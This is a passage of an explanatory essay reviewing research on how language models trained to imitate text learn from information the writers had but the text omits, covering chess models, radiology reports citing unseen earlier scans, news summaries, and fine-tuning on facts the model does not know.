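The reporter has facts that no amount of thought would reveal to someone who wasn't there, but the mathematician's advantage is a month of computation, which a more capable model could match.

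Finished text also rarely shows the search behind it. If the mathematician tried six approaches that failed before finding one that worked, the published paper contains only the seventh. An expert who can see through doors never demonstrates listening for the tiger behind one, and a polished proof never shows a mathematician noticing that an approach has failed. Lab notebooks and forum threads sometimes do, but a model that learns mostly from polished work gets few examples of giving up on an idea, which it will often need to do.

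### Reconstructing the unwritten thinking

Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treat text as the compressed result of a longer process of thought, and use a language model to fill in what the writer left out. They split mathematical web pages into passages of about eight sentences. They gave GPT-4o-mini each passage with the text before it, and it wrote out background knowledge and reasoning that could have led to the passage. For example, where one page stated that a statistical method requires centred data, the added text explained how uncentred data would distort the result.

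They then continued pretraining TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on the passages and thoughts together. They put the thought before its passage in a random half of cases, so that the model learned to generate a thought and then the passage. They put it afterwards in the other half, so that the model learned to infer the thought from the passage.

All but one of the methods compared had the same 480 million tokens of original text and a training budget of 8 billion tokens. The exception received 8 billion tokens of original text without repetition. MATH contains competition problems, and GSM8K contains school word problems.

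| Training data | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Original text, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| Much more original text, without repetition | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Text that GPT-4o-mini rewrote to include reasoning | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| Original text with separate thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |

GPT-4o-mini is much more capable than TinyLlama, so part of the improvement probably came from learning from a better model. That can't explain all of it, because GPT-4o-mini also wrote the reasoning in the third row.

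To reduce the dependence on a stronger model, Ruan and colleagues had TinyLlama write its own thoughts after a short introduction to GPT-4o-mini's. For each passage X it wrote four candidate thoughts, and a program picked one at random with probability proportional to

w = p(Z, X) / q(Z | X)

Here Z is the thought. The numerator is the model's probability of producing the thought and then the passage, so it is high for a thought that is plausible in advance and makes the passage likely. The denominator is the model's probability of proposing that thought after seeing the passage. Dividing by it stops the model from favouring thoughts merely because it proposes them often. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of TinyLlama on the chosen thoughts, had the new model write better ones, and repeated the process.

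Scores on MATH rose for three rounds, and for a fourth if the models were also fine-tuned on mathematics problems. Sampling more candidates per passage helped too. On GSM8K, scores fell over successive rounds unless the models had this fine-tuning, but they stayed above those of models trained only on the original text.

The thoughts are plausible reconstructions and may not match what the writer was thinking. This matters little in mathematics, because any valid derivation is useful. It would matter more for the chemist's paper, where a model that had already seen the passage could write the thought "the yield came to 62%" as though the figure were known beforehand. A learner that copied such thoughts would learn to make up a measurement and then report it. The experiments used mostly mathematical text, so they don't show how serious this problem would be.

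### Whether prediction can demand more than writing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argued in 2023 that training a model only to imitate human text doesn't necessarily limit it to the abilities of the people who wrote the text. He imagined a list on the internet in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. Whoever made the list only had to multiply the primes, which is easy. A model reading from left to right gets the product first, so it has to factor the product to predict the primes, which is very hard for large numbers.

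Yudkowsky made the same point about the results section of a scientific paper. The researchers ran an experiment and wrote down what happened, but a model that predicts the result in advance has to work out how that part of the world behaves. Similarly, people make mistakes without trying, but predicting which mistake someone will make takes a detailed understanding of that person. He concluded that predicting human text is harder than being a human, and that a system trained to do it would be unlikely to end up thinking as humans do.

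The predictor has extra work because it must infer from the text so far what the writer probably knows. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. A novelist can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, but a model that predicts the murderer's name has to work it out from the clues.

Ability alone isn't always enough to predict what comes next in a text. The product of two primes determines them, so a perfect predictor would make no errors on Yudkowsky's list. But a chemist's result depends partly on laws that a clever reader could apply and partly on details of the apparatus that the paper may not mention. If someone has to invent a nonsense word, the text before it may contain almost no information about which word they will choose.

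Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, agreed that imitators aren't capped at human level but thought that parts of this argument were wrong. He argued that knowing how much ability a task takes to do perfectly is little help in predicting what a system with limited resources will learn from attempting it. Some people try to predict lottery numbers, for example, and we can't judge how capable they are from the fact that the task is impossible. A limited predictor does best to put its effort where it reduces error the most for the resources it uses. It would probably treat random slips as random. The simplest way to predict a systematic mistake might be to imitate the process that caused it, which could make the model think more like a person.

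Kulveit added that human brains also predict what their senses will receive, and that this task has no upper limit either. Physicists, for instance, predict the readings of particle detectors. Comparing the difficulty of predicting text with that of "being human" therefore makes little sense unless we specify how well each has to be done.

Yudkowsky answered that he hadn't meant to compare the two tasks in the abstract, and agreed that such a comparison would be false. He claimed that an actual human lacks the abilities to do the model's task, which is enough to refute the argument for a cap. Both therefore accept that training on human text doesn't cap a model at human level. Kulveit still thought that task difficulty was a poor way to compare people with models, and that the comparison has to consider how each system works and what limits it.

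An experiment with prime numbers supports Kulveit on this point. In *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024) trained a network of roughly 400 million parameters on 100 million pairs of primes below 100,000 and their products. When the product came first, it fully determined the larger prime, so the lowest possible loss on that prime was 0. A model that ignored the product would have a loss of 8.98. The trained network reached 8.41, so it extracted less than one bit of information about the prime from the product.

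An ordinary computer program could find the factors by trying at most 9,592 primes, but the network didn't learn even this simple method. It did learn the easier parts of the task, predicting the smaller prime almost perfectly once it had the product and the larger one. It might have factored better with space to write out its working, which the training lines didn't include.

Limited learners can still acquire methods that the source of their data never used. Finzi and colleagues generated sequences from an alphabet of eight symbols, using random tables that gave the probability of each symbol following each other symbol. The generating program looked up each probability in the full table. The model saw only part of the table, followed by 512 symbols generated from the whole of it. It learned to use the visible part and to estimate the rest by counting which symbols had followed which, and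 its loss was as low as these two methods together allow.

In a harder version, Finzi and colleagues hid some of the binary digits that a program had scrambled. The model could still learn to take the missing digits into account, but the computation needed grew exponentially with their number, as if the model had to try every possible combination. This fits both sides of the debate, because learning to predict can produce an ability the source didn't use, but only if the learner can find a way to do it with the computation available.

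Even the order of the text can affect how much a model learns. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games with either the moves or the final position written first. Putting the final position first made the games harder to predict, because the model had to infer the moves that led to it. By the researchers' measure, the model also learned more structure this way, though the difference disappeared with little computation. The measure doesn't show whether the model plays better chess.

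### Averaging over many writers

A language model learns from millions of people, and usually nothing tells it who wrote a given page. The writer's identity is then part of the hidden information, and the averaged policy becomes

P(A | O) = Σᵢ P(i | O) · Pᵢ(A | O)

where Pᵢ is the policy of writer i and P(i | O) is the probability that writer i wrote the text so far. Spelling, technical terms and subject matter all provide clues to the writer, so these weights change from one page to the next.

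Averaging over many writers can dilute what the best-informed one knows. Suppose a historian checks the archives and writes that a bridge opened in 1874, while nine other people copy the date 1847 from a misprinted guidebook. A model that imitates all ten without distinguishing between them gives the correct date a probability of 10%.

Imitating many writers can also cancel out their errors. Suppose instead that each writer gives the right date 30% of the time and otherwise picks evenly among 20 wrong ones. A model that matches their answers gives the right date a probability of 30% and each wrong date 3.5%. If it samples from these probabilities, it is right as often as a typical writer, but if it always chooses the most probable date, it is right every time.

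A setting called temperature, written τ, controls this choice. The model picks each option with probability proportional to its original probability raised to the power 1/τ. At τ = 1 the probabilities are unchanged, and as τ approaches 0 the model almost always picks the most probable option.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used this effect to train chess models that outplayed everyone in their training data. They trained separate models on games from Lichess, a free chess site, by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. Each model had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the text of a game move by move, without being given the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings.

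The researchers then measured each model's strength in 300 games against a standard chess program. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not outperform those players.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a low temperature is necessary for the model to outperform the best expert when every expert is equally likely to supply the answer in every situation. At τ = 1, the model's expected reward is the average of the experts' expected rewards, which can't exceed the best expert's. Lowering the temperature turns the average into something like a majority vote, which does better than the best expert if the good move wins often enough.

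Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Low-temperature sampling raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points over ordinary sampling, but by more than 5 in some positions. We would expect this if weak players mostly play sensibly but blunder at different moments.

The vote also needs enough variety among the voters. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, players rated up to 1000 chose more varied moves than those rated up to 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. This explanation remains a hypothesis because the measurement left out most of the middle of the game, where nearly every position is unique.

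Low temperature makes shared errors worse. In the misprinted guidebook example, a model that always picks the most common date outputs 1847 every time. Low temperature also doesn't provide missing facts about a particular case. The office assistant that can't see the calendar would always give Tuesday as the meeting day, because that is the most common day. It would be right 50% of the time instead of 38%, and would never mention the other days.

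### Choosing among writers and combining them

A model can sometimes avoid shared errors by giving more weight to people who know the subject. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly and 20% of questions about cryptography, and a cryptographer does the reverse. Each is right 55% of the time on an even mixture of questions. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, a model that imitates this text is right 76% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2), even without lowering the temperature. If they write equally about both subjects, the model is right only 55% of the time.

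Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, express this condition for two experts, a and b, as

E[ (rₐ(x) − r_b(x)) · (g(a | x) − g(b | x)) ] > 0

Here r is how well each expert does on question x, and g is the probability that text about x comes from that expert. The model can outperform both experts only if, on average, the better expert on a question also writes more about it.

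They tested this and the majority vote with invented facts, which a model couldn't have learned beforehand. In the voting test, each simulated expert knew 20% of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on text from 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but only about as many as a single expert at temperature 1. In another test, each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts but wrote mostly about those. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect.

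Combining knowledge from different people was harder. One writer may know only who taught a composer, and another only where that teacher was born, so neither can say where the composer's teacher was born. A model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for guesses based on which names appear together. Accuracy rose above 60% when the model first named the linking person or thing, which splits the problem into two questions, each of which at least one expert could answer.

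### When one error spoils the rest of the text

Voting works well in chess partly because a game usually remains playable after a mistake. In a long calculation, an early error can make everything after it useless. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, studied how a learner can match an expert's best performance when its only examples include such errors. In their model, the expert's observed policy is

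π_noisy(A | O) = (1 − η) · π*(A | O) + η · ν(A | O)

where π* is the policy the learner wants to match, η is the probability of noise at each step and ν is the policy that generates the noise. The authors contrast this with a 2024 result by Foster, Block and Misra. When the expert is free of noise and the learner can represent its policy, behaviour cloning with log-loss needs an amount of data that doesn't depend explicitly on the number of steps, T. In the worst case, correction on the learner's own path offers no advantage over it.

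With noise, however, off-policy learning can require data proportional to (1 − η)^(−(T + 2)), which grows exponentially with T. If η is 0.2 and the task has 31 steps, only about one recording in 1,000 is free of noise throughout, so most recordings may contain no information about what a good expert would do near the end. On-policy learning avoids this because the learner's own actions determine the next situation. A noisy label is then a mistake about one step and doesn't affect the situations that follow. When the type and amount of noise are known, the data needed for on-policy learning grows at most with T². With η still at 0.2, going from 10 steps to 31 multiplies the off-policy requirement by about 108 and the on-policy one by less than 10.

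Sriraman and colleagues tested this by training small models to add 31 numbers and give the remainder after division by 7, writing out each intermediate step. The noisy expert had a 20% chance of an error at each token, and after its first error it wrote only random tokens. Models trained on this expert by behaviour cloning learned nothing useful, even after more than a million interactions with it, but those trained with two versions of NAIL, the researchers' own on-policy method, reached perfect accuracy. With a noise-free expert, models learned fastest by behaviour cloning.

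Standard on-policy distillation also failed with the noisy expert, so having the student generate the text wasn't enough. NAIL has the student write its most probable token at every step, while the standard method has it sample. Sampling can lead the student into an error, after which the expert's advice is useless. In a second test on school mathematics, an expert with its temperature set to 4 never got an answer right, and only one version of NAIL learned from it to solve any problems.

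The theory assumes a simple form of noise. When the learner doesn't know what the noise looks like, the guarantee also requires that the expert would always choose the same action without the noise, and that the noise is spread thinly over many possible actions. A misconception shared by many writers violates the second condition because it leads them to make the same error.

*Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* offers another explanation for why on-policy distillation works, arguing that most of the benefit comes from making the student less likely to choose improbable tokens, and little from the teacher's guidance. A method that did this without a teacher raised a small model's average score on a mathematics competition by 35.41 points, 16.77 more than on-policy distillation did. The training may therefore work somewhat like lowering the temperature, by removing errors from what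 the student could already do.

Pretraining on existing text is off-policy. Developers can't ask the original writers how they would continue a sentence that the model has begun, so if they want corrections to text the model generates, they need new human annotators or another model as the teacher.

### Separating imitation from reward

Many capable models learn from more than imitation. Ruan and colleagues contrast their work with o1 and R1, reasoning models that OpenAI and DeepSeek trained using reinforcement learning with rewards for verified answers. A model trained this way can try a method that no writer demonstrated, and training reinforces the method if the answer is right. AlphaZero, the game-playing program that Finzi and colleagues discuss, reached superhuman strength at chess by playing itself, given only the rules and no human games.

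Superhuman results from such systems therefore don't show what imitation can do alone. This includes any 2026 result from a language model trained further by reward after pretraining, because the reward training may have added an ability that the human text lacked. A cleaner test would compare a model trained only to predict text with the best of the people who wrote that text.

The chess experiment by Zhang and colleagues is a test of this kind, but its models were still far weaker than the best human players. The researchers point out that removing errors does not show that a model can find solutions beyond the reach of any human expert. The account by Abreu and colleagues likewise does not cover the discovery of new skills.

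## Medical reports and summaries that draw on unseen material

Documents rarely show everything the writer knew, but in radiology the missing information is often easy to identify. A radiologist examining a chest X-ray usually also has the patient's earlier scans, and may write that the lungs are "unchanged since the previous scan". If a developer trains a model on single X-rays paired with these reports, the model learns to write comparisons with scans it never received. Here O is the current image and the report so far, A is the next word, and U is the earlier scan.

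In *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn that such comparisons can do harm, because a false "stable" may delay treatment and a false "worsening" may lead to unnecessary procedures.

Researchers can count these errors by searching for words such as "unchanged". They can also test the cause, either by removing comparisons from the training data or by giving the model the earlier scans. Most factual errors can't be counted or traced this way. If a model reports pneumonia in healthy lungs, it may have misread the image or lacked something the radiologist knew, and researchers can't tell which from the error alone. Counts of such errors also depend on the method. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a keyword search found errors in 61.9% of one model's outputs, while a language model acting as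 judge found errors with direct clinical impact in 36.4%.

### How often models cite scans they never received

Most of this research uses MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of 377,110 chest X-rays with their reports. Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, found that 76.3% of the reports contain at least one of 18 keywords associated with comparisons, such as "unchanged", "prior" and "stable". This slightly overcounts the reports that make comparisons, because a phrase like "bony changes" matches a keyword but describes the current image.

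If a model learns the averaged policy, it should mention comparisons with earlier scans about as often as radiologists do. In *MAIRA-2*, Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues (2024) trained a model without earlier scans, and it mentioned comparisons at close to the radiologists' rate of 75%. Radiologists mentioned a side view of the chest in about 36% of reports, and a model trained without side views mentioned them nearly as often.

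Quigley, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation*, found references to earlier scans in 43.0% of the reports their model generated. The lower figure may partly reflect a narrower search, since they describe looking for sentences that contain "prior" or "compar", which would miss "unchanged" and "stable".

### Removing comparisons from the training data

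Quigley and colleagues then deleted every sentence their search had flagged and retrained the model. References to earlier scans fell by 99.8%, which would leave them in fewer than one report in a thousand. The model also became slightly better at recognising disease in images. However, its clinical score, which measures how well the conditions in its reports match those in the radiologists' reports, fell by 4.0%.

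The deleted sentences often contained findings as well as comparisons, which probably explains why deleting them did harm. In one MIMIC-CXR report, the sentence that begins "Compared to the prior radiograph" is also the one that mentions pneumonia, so deleting it removes the diagnosis.

The 99.8% figure is also somewhat inflated, because the same search was used to choose the sentences to delete and to measure the result. A sample report from the cleaned model still describes the outline of the middle of the chest as "stable in appearance".

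Ramesh and colleagues had tried a more careful approach the year before, editing sentences to keep the findings in them. One method used GPT-3 to rewrite the sentences, which they estimated would cost $92,000 for all of MIMIC-CXR, or $16,560 if a smaller model first picked out those that needed it. The other used a small model to mark each word as "keep" or "remove", and they adopted it because it was cheaper and more accurate. They developed it with only 103 hand-edited reports.

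They used the edited data to retrain a system that chooses existing reports or sentences to match an X-ray. A radiologist and two medical students removed comparisons from the test reports. The system's best score for matching the medical findings in these edited reports rose from 0.108 to 0.111. The gain is small, and some of it may only reflect that both the system's reports and the test reports lacked comparisons.

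Deleting single words can leave broken sentences, such as "There is seen moderate congestive heart failure vascular cephalization". Sentences that report a finding only relative to an earlier scan are harder to fix. "Heart size is stable", for example, doesn't indicate whether the heart is normal or enlarged. The medical annotators replaced such sentences with descriptions of the heart's current state, but a program that has only the text can't determine which description is correct.

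### Training on pairs of reports

Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) corrected an already trained model in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*. They had GPT-4 edit 19,806 reports that probably contained comparisons. GPT-4 kept lines in which it found no comparison, rewrote lines that contained both a comparison and a current finding, and deleted the rest. For example, it changed "Consolidation has worsened" to "Consolidation is present".

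Direct preference optimisation trains a model on such pairs. For an image and its background information x, an edited report y⁺ and the original y⁻, the loss is

L = −log σ( β · [ log (π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log (π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)) ] )

Here π₀ is the model before this training, β is a constant and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the model raises the probability of the edited report relative to the original. Behaviour cloning would only raise the probability of the edited report.

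Most lines are the same in both versions, so Banerjee and colleagues also tried giving less weight to lines unrelated to comparisons. A radiologist or a trainee then checked each model's reports on 33 patients' studies for errors serious enough to affect treatment.

| Further training | Lines citing earlier scans, per report | Reports with at least one | Reports with a serious error |
|---|---|---|---|
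| None | 1.34 | 51.6% | 64% |
| Copy the edited reports | 1.28 | 56.0% | 61% |
| Prefer the edited reports, all lines equal | 0.42 | 27.4% | 64% |
| The same, unrelated lines at half weight | 0.28 | 20.9% | 85% |
| The same, unrelated lines ignored | 0.39 | 25.2% | 70% |

Preference training reduced the number of lines citing earlier scans by a factor of 3.2 to 4.8. The version with the largest reduction also made serious errors in about 28 of the 33 reports, compared with 21 for the original model. The sample is small, but this version also had the worst clinical scores of the three on automatic measures across the full test set of original reports. Even the best version cited earlier scans in a fifth of its reports.

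Copying the edited reports hardly helped. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that better data alone can't solve the problem, but their figures suggest that the editing left too many references to earlier scans. GPT-4 removed only about 60% of them, leaving 23,169 lines that cited earlier scans, or 1.17 per report. A model that matched this data would write about 1.17 such lines per report, and theirs wrote 1.28. Quigley and colleagues had removed nearly every sentence that their search could detect, and copying then worked well by the same measure.

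Preference training probably tolerates poor editing because it depends on the difference between the two reports. If GPT-4 leaves a comparison unedited, the line appears in both versions and its effects largely cancel out.

### Giving the model the earlier scans

Removing comparisons with earlier scans from the training reports resembles restricting a driving expert to what the learner can see. A model trained this way can't compare scans even when a doctor gives it an earlier one. The alternative is to train the model with the earlier scans that the expert had.

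This can reduce false comparisons even when no earlier scan is available. If the training data include patients with and without earlier scans, the model can learn that comparisons mostly appear when there is an earlier scan. Bannur and colleagues found that a model trained with earlier scans made far fewer comparisons when they withheld those scans. A model trained with side views mentioned them in only 5.1% of the reports it generated without them.

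Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, tested this with more kinds of information. They gave models several views of the chest, the reason for the examination, details of how staff took the images, and up to two earlier studies with their reports. They compared two versions of MedGemma, a medical model with 4 billion parameters, one trained with this information and one without. Neither version had the information during the test, so any comparison they wrote with earlier studies had no basis.

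They searched for 33 words and phrases such as "new", "stable" and "worsened". In the findings section, which describes the image in detail, the share of reports containing any of them fell from 22.9% to 10.7%. In the impression, which summarises the conclusions, it fell from 43.8% to 25.8%.

Some of the remaining comparisons probably come from gaps in the data. About 64% of the MIMIC-CXR studies that Bannur and colleagues used for training came with an earlier study, but about 75% of reports in the collection mention a comparison. Some radiologists therefore probably had scans that the collection lacks, so the model still trains on comparisons with scans it doesn't receive. Kang and colleagues' limit of two earlier studies may have the same effect.

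The extra information also made the reports more accurate, but only when the model had it in testing as well as in training. On a 100-point measure of how well its reports matched the diagnoses in radiologists' impressions, MedGemma scored 52.7 without the information, 57.1 with it in both training and testing, and 51.6 with it only in training. Earlier studies and the notes comparing them with the current scan accounted for 1.2 points of the improvement, and the other information accounted for the rest.

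A model given the patient's earlier report can copy it instead of examining the new image. *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared models with a program that resubmits the previous report. GPT-5, GPT-4o and MedGemma were only marginally better than this program. Copying the earlier report resembles the way some driving networks fail by repeating the previous steering angle, and it matters most when the patient's condition has changed.

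Liu and colleagues trained their own model with supervised fine-tuning, then with rewards for report quality. It clearly outperformed copying, including for patients who had improved or developed new problems. Its reports were generally worst for patients' first scans, when there was no earlier report to draw on.

Two systems from later in 2026 explicitly account for whether a patient has an earlier scan. *ALTER* (2026) writes reports on CT scans and, when there is no earlier scan, switches off the parts of its network that handle comparisons. *TALON* (2026) uses one model for both first visits and patients with several earlier X-rays. It compares each earlier scan with the current one separately, because a recent scan may reveal a sudden change while an older one may show that a condition is long-standing. It improved most when more history was available, but *TALON* still lists the varying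 time between scans as an open problem.

### Suppressing comparisons in a finished model

A hospital may want to use an existing model without retraining it. Li and colleagues took pairs of reports on the same image, one with comparisons and one without, and measured how the model's internal activity differed between them. They averaged the differences over several kinds of comparison, such as "improved" and "worsened", so that the medical content would tend to cancel out. As the model wrote, they shifted its activity away from comparisons. A hospital could turn this adjustment off when an earlier scan is available.

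On MIMIC-CXR, sentences with false comparisons fell from 0.22 to 0.16 per report, and the model's clinical score improved. The effect was larger on a second collection of X-rays but almost absent on a third. The method had no effect on another model, LLaVA-Med, though the keyword search had found almost no comparisons in that model's reports to begin with.

The shift can also change findings. In one example, it removed the comparisons but also changed the reported location of a catheter's tip from one vein to another.

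Another option is to detect doubtful reports and pass them to a radiologist. In *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had a model write ten more reports on each image and measured how well they agreed with the original. Rejecting the reports with the least agreement lowered the share that cited earlier scans, while rejecting reports at random didn't. But agreement is an imperfect guide, because a model can repeat the same false comparison every time. The sentence with the most agreement was also the most accurate in only 59.1% of reports.

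The choice of remedy depends mainly on how people will use the model. Careful editing suits a system that will only receive single images. If earlier scans will sometimes be available, the model needs training examples both with and without them. The published percentages can't be used to rank the remedies, because the studies used different models and searched for different words.

### News summaries with facts missing from the article

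Researchers had found a similar problem in news summaries. XSum, a widely used collection, pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Each summary is the article's original opening sentence, which the collection's creators removed from the text. If a person's first name or age appeared only in that sentence, the model has to produce it even though it is missing from the input.

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) found that more than 70% of the one-sentence summaries that models wrote contained something the article contradicted or didn't support. Most of this content was unsupported, and over 90% of the unsupported content was wrong. *FEQA* (2020) reports that models trained on XSum more often added unsupported material, while models trained on another news collection, whose summaries stay closer to the articles' wording, more often contradicted the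 article.

*Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) describes XSum's reference summaries as likely to contain unsupported facts, and presents a method for correcting suspect names and other details in a model's finished summary. The method changed 13.3% of summaries. Among these, a measure of agreement with the article rose from 22.5% to 25.6%, but word overlap with the reference summaries fell. If a reference summary contains an unsupported fact, a model can score better on word overlap, the usual measure, by guessing that fact than by leaving it out.

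Unlike the contents of an earlier scan, a fact missing from a news article may be something the model learned elsewhere. If an article mentions a country's prime minister without naming them, the model may be able to supply the correct name. The 2020 study found that among models' unsupported additions, the share that were true was highest for models pretrained on other text. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) therefore separated true additions from false ones and trained a summariser with a reward for factual accuracy, so that it could still add facts it knew.

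## Fine-tuning on answers the model does not know

A radiology model that makes up a comparison could have been given the missing scan. When someone asks a chat assistant who founded a company, there is usually no document to supply, so the model must answer from what it learned in pretraining. The annotators who write example answers for supervised fine-tuning use their own knowledge or look things up, and they can't tell which facts the model has already learned.

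John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in an April 2023 talk that this mismatch teaches models to make things up. According to the technology news site The Decoder, he described a pretrained model as containing something like a graph of linked facts, and fine-tuning as teaching it to answer from that graph. Suppose one training example asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and gives the answer "sci-fi". If the model learned this in pretraining, the example trains it to state a fact it has. Suppose another example asks for the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, and the model has never encountered *Solo*. This example trains it to name a film without having learned which one is right. Both answers are correct, so checking the data for errors wouldn't reveal the problem.

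Schulman also described the opposite problem, in which training leads a model to withhold what it knows. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, expects this when developers train one model on another's answers. If the teacher replied "I don't know" to a question the student could have answered, the student learns not to answer it. Leo Gao had already made the general point in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021). He argued that a model becomes overconfident when it imitates a demonstrator who knows more than it does, and underconfident when the demonstrator knows less.

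Goldberg restates the argument in terms of two possible outcomes. A model trained on a fact it doesn't know may just memorise that answer, which does no harm but helps with only one question. Or it may generalise from the example and learn to produce an answer whether or not it knows one.

One reader of Goldberg's post objected that in OpenAI's InstructGPT results, models with only supervised fine-tuning made things up less often than models that were also trained by reward. Another replied that this held only for the largest model. A third asked why the model wouldn't learn the new fact, since fine-tuning normally changes the whole network. At the time, nobody in the discussion could point to an experiment that varied how much of the training data a model already knew.

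### Sorting facts by what the model knows

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran that experiment on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used short factual questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Before any fine-tuning, they put each question to the model with ten different sets of four worked examples. For each set, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, giving 170 answers per question and more than 15 million in total. They then sorted the questions into four groups.

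| Group | How the model answered | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most probable answer always right | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| Maybe known | Most probable answer sometimes right | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| Weakly known | Only a random sample ever right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
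| Unknown | Never right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

"Known" here means only that the model can produce the right answer when asked. Sorting questions this way seems to work, because the models got at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions right even after fine-tuning.

Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts. The test questions were about other facts, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned in pretraining. If its accuracy fell, it was getting worse at using that knowledge.

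The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its test accuracy usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples from the training set made almost no difference to accuracy at that point. After 50 passes, the model had learned all the examples, and the unknown ones clearly hurt accuracy. When they made up half the training set, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8%.

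The harm grew roughly in a straight line:

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 · (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 · (unknown examples learned / all examples)

So if a tenth of the training set consists of unknown facts and the model learns them all, accuracy drops by about 0.8 percentage points. This formula accounted for 86% of the variation in accuracy. The worst case was a model trained only on unknown facts. It answered 95.6% of the highly known test questions correctly at its peak, but only 55.8% after 50 passes.

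A model trained on maybe-known facts, which it could recall only sometimes, scored 43.6%, while one trained only on highly known facts scored 40.5%. Practice on maybe-known facts made the model better at recalling others like them. However, when Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 7 billion parameters only on maybe-known facts in *Gradual Learning*, about 21% of the facts it had known well dropped into a lower group. Some of that drop is chance, because the groups shift a little whenever someone repeats the test. To remedy the loss, they trained the model again on the facts that had become maybe known, mixed with some well-known ones so that it would retain those too.

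Gekhman and colleagues also tested seven kinds of question that were absent from training. Learning unknown answers to questions such as where a place is located made the model worse at questions such as who founded an organisation. They took this as a sign that the model had learned a general behaviour of answering without grounds, as Schulman hypothesised. But the test doesn't rule out the alternative explanation that storing new facts damages old ones.

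When trained with "I don't know" in place of the unknown answers, the model answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Across all test questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, and right answers from 43% to about 36%. The model therefore withheld some answers it could have given, but it avoided about five wrong answers for every right one it lost.

### The blind guess

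Gekhman and colleagues mostly measured what happened to facts the model already knew. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied questions the model couldn't answer. They proposed that the model falls back on the single response that would have minimised its training loss across all the unfamiliar examples. They call this a "blind guess" because it ignores the question. Under log-loss, the blind guess is the average distribution of answers in the unfamiliar examples, much like an averaged policy in which the question provides no useful information.

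Kang and colleagues showed this by fine-tuning models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. In both sets, the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. The correct answers to unfamiliar questions were also spread evenly in the first set, but for the second set the researchers selected only unfamiliar questions whose correct answer was B or C. On unfamiliar test questions, the first model's guesses approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second model's approached half B and half C. On familiar test questions, both models favoured the correct letter.

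A second test used trivia questions with written answers. One model trained on the correct answer to every question, and gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. Another trained on "I don't know" for the unfamiliar questions, and increasingly declined them. A third trained on just as many "I don't know" examples, scattered at random over familiar and unfamiliar questions, and declined both kinds at about the same rate. The models' behavior therefore depended much more on which questions were paired with "I don't know" than on how many were.

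This fits Schulman's hypothesis well. If annotators always answer, the unfamiliar examples all have confident answers, so the model's blind guess is also a confident answer. But Kang and colleagues tested questions that were fairly clearly either familiar or unfamiliar, and they note that many real questions are partly familiar.

### Damage to facts the model already had

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the loss of known facts and reaches a different conclusion from the 2024 study, which Gekhman also worked on. It defines a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning.

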